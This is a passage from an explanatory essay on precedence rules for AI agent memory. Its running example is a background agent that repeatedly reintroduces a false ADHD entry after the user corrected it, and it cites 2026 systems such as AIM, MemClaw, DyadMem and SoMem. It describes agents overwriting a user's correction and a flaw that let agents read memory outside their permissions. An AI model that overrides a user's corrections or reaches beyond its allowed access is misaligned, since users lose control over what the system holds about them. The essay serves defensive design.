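A replacement should also inherit the protection of the entry it replaces. Otherwise, once the agent had recorded a real diagnosis, the new entry would count as the agent's own, and the next background pass could reword it.

The rule is designed for memory made up of separate entries. A prose summary like ChatGPT's has no natural place to record who wrote each sentence and when. A program could still store the user's sentences separately and insert them unchanged each time the model rewrites the rest.

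### Why the date of the evidence has to count

Suppose a background process rereads the 10 January chat on 20 April and writes "The user has ADHD". If the program dates the entry by when the agent wrote it, the entry is newer than the user's 3 March correction, and the error replaces the correction. If the program dates the entry by the chat it came from, the entry is older than the correction, and the correction stays.

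The difference grows with each pass. Every pass gives the error a later write date, while the parent's correction keeps the date on which she made it. Under a rule based on write dates, the error therefore has to get through only one pass to override her correction. If the rule uses the date of the January chat instead, the correction wins every time, because that date never changes.

Some systems give dates a lot of weight when they rank entries. One is AIM, a memory service for several users and agents that Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues built at Microsoft (*AIM*, 2026). It scores each entry it finds by averaging the entry's relevance and its recency compared with the other entries found, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If a search finds only two entries, the newer gets 1 for recency and the older gets 0, so the older entry's score can't exceed 0.5 and the newer one's can't fall below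 it.

If this formula were applied to the parent, a correction with a relevance of 0.9 would score 0.45, and a newer error with a relevance of 0.6 would score 0.8. AIM extracts facts as messages arrive, so the message date and the write date are practically the same. In a system that also rereads old chats, a similar formula would rank the error first if it used the write date.

### Five cases

The table applies the rule to five writes by the agent. In each, the stored entry is the parent's correction of 3 March.

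| What the agent tries to write | What the write rests on | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| "The user has ADHD", after rereading an old chat | Her question of 10 January | Discards it, because she has already rejected this evidence |
| "A doctor has diagnosed the user with ADHD" | Her message of 12 November reporting the diagnosis | Replaces the correction and keeps it as an earlier version |
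| "The user is dealing with ADHD and likes short plans", a merge of two entries | The two entries, with no new message | Keeps her sentence as it is and lists the merge as a proposal |
| "The user has an ADHD assessment in May" | An email from a clinic, addressed to her | Holds the entry and asks her whether the assessment is for her or her daughter |
| "The user has ADHD and prefers short answers", a rewrite made from an outdated copy | Text the agent read before her correction | Refuses it and makes the agent read the current version |

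The clinic's email is newer than the correction and may well be accurate, but it did not come from the user. The parent may have booked the appointment in her own name, and in that case a program that trusted the most recent document would restore the error. The agent can settle the matter by asking the user.

Asking her about the merge in the middle of a conversation would be annoying, since nothing has happened that she needs to know about. The program could instead show her the suggested wording the next time she opens the settings page. Meanwhile, the agent can tidy up everything around her sentence.

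The last case needs a version check, which is separate from deciding whose edit takes precedence. The program gives each entry a version number and raises it by one at every change. A writer has to send the number of the version it read along with its edit. Suppose the background agent reads version 7 at 20:00 and the parent saves version 8 at 20:01. When the agent sends its rewrite at 20:02 with the number 7, the program rejects it. The comparison and the write have to happen as one indivisible step, or another write could happen between them.

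As with Letta's merge conflicts, the agent then has the correction in its input but still chooses the new text. The version check does not stop it from overwriting the correction on the next attempt, so the other tests have to follow.

### Recognising the same fact

The tests begin only after the program detects that a write conflicts with a user's entry. As with a lock on user edits, detecting the conflict requires a model, which can miss a paraphrase such as "The user has attention deficit disorder".

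Storing facts in a fixed form can reduce the difficulty. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this in MemClaw, their memory service for groups of agents. A fact in MemClaw can have a subject, a property and a value, such as a billing service, its region and the region's name. When two writes give different values for the same subject and property, MemClaw marks the older one as outdated.

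The researchers sent 200 pairs of contradictory facts to the live service. In all 90 pairs where it accepted both writes, the newer fact replaced the older. Matching the facts was easy because the test supplied the same subject and property for both writes. An earlier version of the test used a property that the service did not treat as having a single value, and the service skipped the comparison without a warning. For the parent's correction to replace the error, a model would have to file both under the same property, which P-Mem often failed to do, and the service would have to treat ADHD status as having a single value.

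MemClaw's duplicate filter also rejected 206 of the 400 writes before the system compared any values, partly because a statement and its contradiction can be nearly identical as text. Margalit and colleagues can't say how many rejections had that cause, since their test texts were also too similar. "The user has ADHD" and "The user doesn't have ADHD" differ so little that a duplicate filter could discard the parent's correction as something the system already has. The system should therefore check for conflicts with user edits before it removes any duplicates.

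### Finding what the error produced

Correcting one entry doesn't fix the others that came from it. Doyle's program would find them by following the justifications, if the justifications are complete.

MemClaw can store such links. In another test, Margalit and colleagues used 50 chains of four entries, where each write recorded the earlier entry it came from. They could trace every chain back to its start, with the right writer at each step. But the test program had supplied the links, so the result shows that the service keeps links reliably, not whether a model would report the right ones.

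There is also more than one kind of link to record. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from everything that influenced it. They point out that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The entry about short blocks may cite the parent's requests for weekly plans as evidence, although the agent would never have written the entry without the diagnosis. A search for entries that cite the error would miss it.

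A program can record influence without relying on the model's account by logging which entries were in the model's input at each write. This would flag the entry about short blocks, along with every other entry the agent wrote while the error was in its input. To narrow the list, the program could generate each flagged entry again with the error left out. Entries that come out the same can stay, and the rest become proposals. This is the same removal test as for old chats, and it could take a lot of computation for an error that had been in memory for a year.

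### Establishing that the user said it

Because the rule gives so much weight to the user's word, the program has to identify which writes come from the user. This is fairly simple for direct edits. The program sets the author field according to how the write arrived, so an edit from the settings page counts as the user's and a tool call counts as the agent's. The agent must have no way of setting the field itself.

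MemClaw identifies each agent by the agent's own login key and removes any identity the agent has added to the request. Margalit and colleagues still found that one way of reading an entry did not check which agent was making the request, so an agent could read entries belonging to a group it had no permission to see. The operators fixed the fault the next day, and in a repeat test all 36 such requests failed. A rule on user edits could have the same weakness if it covered the function for updating an entry but not those for deleting one, replacing a whole block or restoring a backup.

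What a user says in conversation is harder to verify, because a program can confirm that a message came from the parent's account and contains the words the agent cites, but not that the words are her own. Suppose the parent followed Anthropic's advice after the August changeover and pasted her exported memory into a chat, using an export that predated her correction. The pasted text would contain "The user has ADHD" under her name, with a later date than the correction, and would pass the first test of the illustrative rule.

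A rule that checks only dates and authorship would also let the user's joke about having ADHD overwrite her correction. She made the joke herself, after the correction, and a model that reads only that message may well conclude that she has ADHD. The rule can't prevent this because the mistake is in how the model interprets her words. The program could instead ask her before replacing any of her entries, even when the replacement is based on something she said later. It would then catch the joke, but it would also ask a slightly foolish question after she announced a real diagnosis. That seems acceptable for health and other sensitive subjects, but probably not for a preferred airline seat.

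### A rule in the prompt or a rule in code

A developer can put a precedence rule in the model's instructions or in the program that carries out the model's writes. An instruction such as "Never change what the user has corrected" can cover paraphrases and unforeseen cases, but the model may not follow it. A check in the program runs on every write, but it can use only information that the system has stored in a form the program can compare.

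| Question | Can code settle it? |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the stored entry? | Yes, if the program fills in the author |
| Is the cited message later than the correction? | Yes |
| Has the writer read the latest version? | Yes |
| Does the write concern the same fact? | Only if both entries use the same fixed form |
| Does the cited message support the write? | No |
| Did the user mean it seriously? | No |

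Models often choose the wrong entries to delete, which is one reason to use code wherever possible. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a new conversation, the correct list of facts from it, and the correct memory from before the conversation. Each model had to list the entries to remove and the ones to add. On average, 84.1 per cent of the deletions proposed by the 16 open-weight models were wrong, compared with 78.1 per cent for the four proprietary models. Larger models did not do consistently better.

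The test was strict. It counted a deletion as right only if it named the exact entry the annotators had marked, so a model that removed the other of two similar entries would have failed. The conversations were also artificial, and the averages cover more than corrections. Still, the models had a perfect memory and a perfect list of new facts, which no real agent has. Better instructions might lower the error rate, but a program that blocks the agent from deleting the user's entries would protect the parent's correction at any error rate.

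AIM states precedence rules in words, in the instructions Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-4o for generating test conversations and in the checklist for the people who reviewed them. Memory may contain only what the user explicitly provided, so the assistant's own remark about the parent's ADHD could not have become an entry. But a statement by the user that contradicts an existing entry always leads to an update. The instructions give the example of a user who says "I am vegetarian" and later "I eat meat". This is again a rule that the newest statement wins, and the parent's joke could trigger it.

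On the resulting 672 interactions, AIM chose exactly the expected operations 58.8 per cent of the time with the best of five models. The figure rises to 89.5 per cent when alternatives that a judging model rated reasonable also count. The test measured whether AIM chose to add, read, change or delete. Johnson and colleagues leave validating its conflict resolution to later work.

AIM also has an ownership rule that lets only the user who created an entry change or delete it. This protects users from each other's agents, but it does not protect the parent from her own agent, which acts in her name. The rule also seems incomplete in practice. Before a change or deletion, the algorithm in the paper checks only whether the user is allowed to see the entry, and the paper acknowledges that anyone can alter public entries. For a deletion, the algorithm picks the visible entry most similar to the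 user's message. If the parent typed "Forget that I have ADHD" after correcting the entry, the algorithm might delete her correction.

### Checks on form and checks on meaning

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SoMem, a system that uses code more carefully. It is designed to leave the wording and arrangement of memory entirely to the agent. The agent writes linked documents, in which a footnote to each statement gives the time of the event and the messages that support it. The agent cannot change the original messages.

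Before SoMem applies any edit, it checks that the original messages are unchanged, that every footnote and link points to something that exists, that the dates are valid, and that the agent has written only where it is allowed to. If any check fails, the memory stays as it was. SoMem is a good basis for a precedence rule because it already connects each statement with its evidence and can look up when the user sent a message. A paragraph in SoMem has an identifier, text, evidence and links, but no author, so a rule for user edits would need an author field.

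The checks cover only form, so if the agent shortened the parent's correction to "The user is dealing with ADHD" and kept the footnote to her message, every check would pass. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot guarantee correct or complete content.

SoMem beat the best rival system by 2 to 3.1 percentage points overall on three sets of questions about long conversations. It did less well on facts that had changed. With GPT-6 Luna, it scored 77.6 per cent on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, while the same model with the entire history in its input scored 92.3 per cent. SoMem reached 91.0 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Flash, so its score depends heavily on the model. The researchers also measured the effect of removing parts of the memory, such as the original messages, but they did not measure the effect of removing the checks, so these results don't show how many bad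 edits the checks prevented.

### Holding a write until the user approves it

Under the illustrative rule, a doubtful write is held as a proposal. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, a preliminary report from IBM Research. They note that the agent, the user, other agents and whole organisations may all write to the same memory, and that a store by itself doesn't determine whose write takes precedence. They want each kind of memory to have an order in which entries replace one another, and new entries to have no effect on the agent while they await review. They also want the system to return to its earlier state if a multi-step write fails partway.

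Part of this already exists in their software, altk-evolve. The agent can save and look up memories during a task, but it has no tool for starting a consolidation, which runs through a separate interface that people can see and control. Formal rules for conflicting writes are still listed as an open problem. In the published test on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, an agent completed 73.2 per cent of the tasks with stored guidelines and 69.6 per cent without them. No user corrected an entry during the test, so it doesn't show whether approval protects corrections.

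A single order of precedence may not be enough when organisations can also write to the memory. An employer should probably have the last word on how its staff format invoices, but not on whether one of them has ADHD. The illustrative rule avoids this problem by covering only the user and the agent, which suits a personal assistant better than one used at work.

Approval also depends on the user's patience. If a user has corrected 20 entries, and each has a 2 per cent chance every night of prompting a doubtful write, she would get about 12 questions a month. If the agent's proposals were as poor as the deletions in Tao and colleagues' test, she would have to reject most of them. Discarding evidence that she has already rejected prevents some repeat questions. The assistant could also save each question until the answer matters, and ask about the clinic's email only when the parent next wants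 a weekly plan.

People who get too many questions tend to stop reading them. If the parent taps "yes" to make the question about the clinic go away, the program records the agent's guess as her own statement, with that day's date. The error then has the same protection her correction had, and the agent can't remove it without asking her again.
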